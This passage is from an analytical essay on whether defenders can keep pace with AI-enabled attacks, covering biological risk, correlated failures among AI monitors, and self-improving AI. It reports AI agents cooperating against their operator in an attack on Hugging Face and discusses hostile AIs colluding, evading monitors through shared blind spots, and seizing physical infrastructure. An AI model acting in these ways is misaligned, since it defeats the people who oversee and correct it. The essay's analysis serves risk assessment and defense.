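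They also disagree about how large a lead is dangerous. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind would lose, and would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson considers six months short because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI improves. A six-month lead makes the leader's AI about three times as capable if capability, by some measure, grows 10-fold each year, and 100 times as capable if it grows 10,000-fold.

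Kokotajlo grants that slower progress would leave more time to build defenses, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. His main disagreement with Buterin is about whether defenders will have access to a trustworthy AI close behind the leader. Buterin's defenses need one, and Kokotajlo doubts that it will exist.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people build defenses in time. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Software is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic gave software makers early access to Mythos Preview. But those companies had a direct interest in fixing their products, and few companies have as direct an interest in preventing a pandemic.

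### Rare successes

Miotti's point that attackers need to be lucky only once matters most when a single success would be a catastrophe. If a defense stops 99.9 percent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is still about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000).

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
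|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The number of serious attempts therefore matters as much as the quality of the defense. Perhaps very few people both want a catastrophe and can attempt one. If there are ten attempts in a century, a defense that stops 99.9 percent of attempts will probably stop all ten.

It would be hard to know that a defense was that good. To show with 95 percent confidence that it stops at least 99.9 percent of attempts, testers would need to see about 3,000 attempts in a row fail. Banks routinely get that much data from criminals' attempts, but nobody has it for attempts at catastrophe.

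Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose instead that a defense has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a hole that every attacker would find, and otherwise stops everything. A thousand attempts would still produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one success would fall from 63 percent in the independent case to 0.1 percent. A bank would lose the same amount on average in both cases, but a city facing an attack that needs only one success would be far safer with the second defense. An adversary who has to disable hundreds of power stations at once would have a better chance against the second defense, because independent failures would almost never let him disable that many.

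Both sides can also learn between attempts. A failed attempt may lead the police to the attacker or show defenders what to fix. But an attacker who can practice on a copy of the defender's software learns without revealing himself.

In most cyberattacks, one success isn't enough to cause a catastrophe, since the victim can usually remove the intruder and restore its systems. One success could be enough with a pathogen that spreads from person to person, or with an AI that takes control of whatever people would use to shut it down.

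Even then, the attack may require many steps that defenders can detect. An attack with 20 steps, each with an independent 29 percent chance of detection, goes unnoticed only about once in 1,000 attempts. So moderately good detectors can together provide a very good defense. But if AI lets the attacker carry out half of the steps where nobody can see them, about 3 percent of attempts go unnoticed. Defenders also have to detect the attack early enough to stop it.

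### Adversaries who don't want money

A spammer gives up when filtering makes his campaign unprofitable, but someone who wants to kill people may accept any financial loss. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, and suggests that biological and chemical attacks are still rare because there is less money in them than in cyberattacks. If he is right, their rarity shows that few people have wanted to carry them out, not that defenders could have stopped them.

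He proposes adjusting the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. This is sensible for attacks that start small, but it does not protect against a first attack that is itself catastrophic.

An adversary who doesn't care about profit can still run out of money. Suppose a group has $10 million and each attempt costs $1 million. It can make ten attempts, and if defenders stop 99.9 percent of them, it has about a 1 percent chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, the group can make 1,000 attempts and has a 63 percent chance. Defenders can therefore reduce the danger by making attempts more expensive.

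Governments have more to lose than groups that nobody can hold accountable. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the small number of attacks on critical infrastructure to restraint by states, and warns that AI may give such groups abilities similar to those of states. If the most capable attackers were holding back, the low number of past attacks is weak evidence of how well defenses work.

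Past calm is even less informative if the adversary is patient. Lawfare quotes a 1991 report on computer security that warned of "patient and motivated" adversaries who can exploit a success for the greatest long-term gain. Such an intruder may steal nothing for years, so the victim's recorded losses will be low until the intruder acts.

Buterin thinks a hostile AI could be deterred by the likelihood that its attack would partly fail, particularly if it already held power that it could lose. Such an AI might wait, which would help people if their defenses improved faster than its ability to attack. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month would have little to lose by trying.

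### Defenders that fail together

Similar models can help defenders when both sides are searching for software flaws, but if several layers of defense rely on similar models, an attack that gets past one layer may get past them all.

Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same attack only 0.1 percent of the time. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three miss the same attack at least 5 percent of the time, which is at least 50 times as often. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can use it in every attack.

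Different companies' models do share many mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures, though the improvement still made using several models worthwhile.

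*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than would be expected by chance. A bank that buys monitors from two companies may therefore have less protection than it thinks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. The trend may not have continued in newer models.

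*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are less alarming than they look, because forecasters can have correlated errors without making any mistakes. For example, two forecasters who both give every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors.

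None of these studies tested AI monitors against real attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on correlated failures in deployed systems as limited. Still, the studies are a reason not to count a billion agents running on one company's model as a billion separate checks. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg about the value of open-source AI, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, and he wants as much competition as possible. Abram Demski, replying to Buterin, doubts that competition would be enough, because even hundreds of companies would train their models on similar data with similar methods.

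**Agents that cooperate with each other.** Defensive AIs could also recognize an attack and choose not to stop it. In the discussion Kokotajlo started, Lukas Finnveden argues that several hostile AIs might work together against people and divide the gains. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face against their operator's wishes, but the same company ran all of them, so the incident is weak evidence about whether agents with rival owners would cooperate.

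Davidson asks why hostile AIs wouldn't make a deal with people instead. One of them could expose the others in return for a reward. He argues that people can back their promises with laws and courts, while AIs planning to seize power would have trouble trusting each other. Thane Ruthenis replies that people couldn't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, or check any enforcement tool it gave them. Finnveden supports offering deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Davidson's proposal seems most useful while people can still check what an informant tells them, for example by finding the stolen files it describes.

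### Harm that spreads before a cure arrives

A vaccine takes much longer to produce and deliver than a software patch, and the disease spreads in the meantime. Suppose authorities detect an outbreak at 100 infections and the number doubles every week. After 14 weeks there are about 1.6 million infections. If AI helps researchers deliver a vaccine in seven weeks instead, there are 12,800 when it arrives. Measures that slow the doubling time to two weeks would also hold the number to 12,800 after 14 weeks, and some of them can begin before anyone identifies the disease.

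Attackers already have access to some relevant AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A study cited in the report found that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. In a survey of 375 tools, only 3 percent had any safeguards.

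It is less certain whether such tools help a beginner make a weapon. Early trials found little or no benefit over an internet search, while a newer one found substantial help on harmless substitute tasks. An attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, so defenders might stop an attacker before he has a pathogen.

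The review describes the balance between offensive and defensive AI as uncertain. That judgment covers AI risks in general, but the review's examples of defense include DNA screening, early outbreak detection and medicine stockpiles. The review found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against threats involving AI.

Buterin estimates that better air would cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Without these protections, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would stop growing.

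The estimate depends on wide adoption. If only half of transmission happens in places that get better air, that layer cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of four, and the total reduction is about sevenfold. Each measles case would still lead to about two more. But a disease that normally spreads from each case to three other people would die out, so partial adoption would be well worth having. An engineered pathogen might also evade the tests for a time, and the warnings would do little until someone learned to detect it.

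Air filters work without identifying the pathogen, and they don't require defenders to have AI as capable as the attacker's. Like the chips that reduced card counterfeiting, they protect people only where somebody has installed them.

### Control of the physical world

People currently own the power stations, data centers and network connections that an AI needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in early 2026 models still couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. Defenders have a simple way to stop an AI that depends on rented computers if they can find those computers in time.

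This advantage shrinks as institutions let AI run more of their equipment. In the AI 2027 scenario, companies and governments hand over that control voluntarily because they trust the system. Kokotajlo argues that by then France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China, even if nobody could hack its power grid.

Finnveden suggests that governments keep different suppliers' AIs in charge of different military units, so that a single hostile system wouldn't command them all. He still worries that the systems might cooperate with each other. Kokotajlo expects governments to reject the idea because it would slow them down in a race. Keeping people in charge of the physical switches would also slow them down, since human approval takes time.

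### A self-improving AI on a fraction of the compute

Zuckerberg's most important concession in his essay for Meta is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to improve it further. He writes that such a system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute.

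At that rate, the fraction is about 1 percent. If the self-improving system had 1 of every 100 units of the world's compute, that unit would do the work of 100, and everyone else would have 99.

This removes the premise about resources that Zuckerberg's security argument mainly depends on. Defenders could still own 99 percent of the computers but would no longer have more effective compute. They would also lack an equally good model unless they obtained the same improvements. Using every available computer for defense wouldn't be enough if stopping each unit of attack took at least one unit of defense.

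Zuckerberg's simplest remedy is for several developers to reach self-improvement at about the same time. Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a small lead might grow. If all AIs improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant, but if the growth rate rises as an AI becomes more capable, the leader pulls away.

For example, suppose each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, and one AI starts 10 percent ahead. When the second AI is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the leader is 100 times as capable as it was, and 11 times as capable as the second. Real progress may slow as improvements become harder to find, in which case the second AI could catch up.

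Zuckerberg also wants companies to devote a significant majority of their compute to people's own goals. This would give people's agents most of the intelligence only if they also received the efficiency gains that the self-improving system finds. People would have to trust the system to hand over those gains honestly, or be able to check its work. Zuckerberg notes that a developer who gives such a system too little compute will fall behind, so every company has a reason to give it more. He also proposes that developers watch the system's goals and coordinate if they see signs of harm, but this works only if the signs appear before the system has a decisive lead.

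Buterin writes that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He supports spreading AI widely to prevent this, but he also thinks slowing down superintelligence would make the world safer. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign rivals race ahead.
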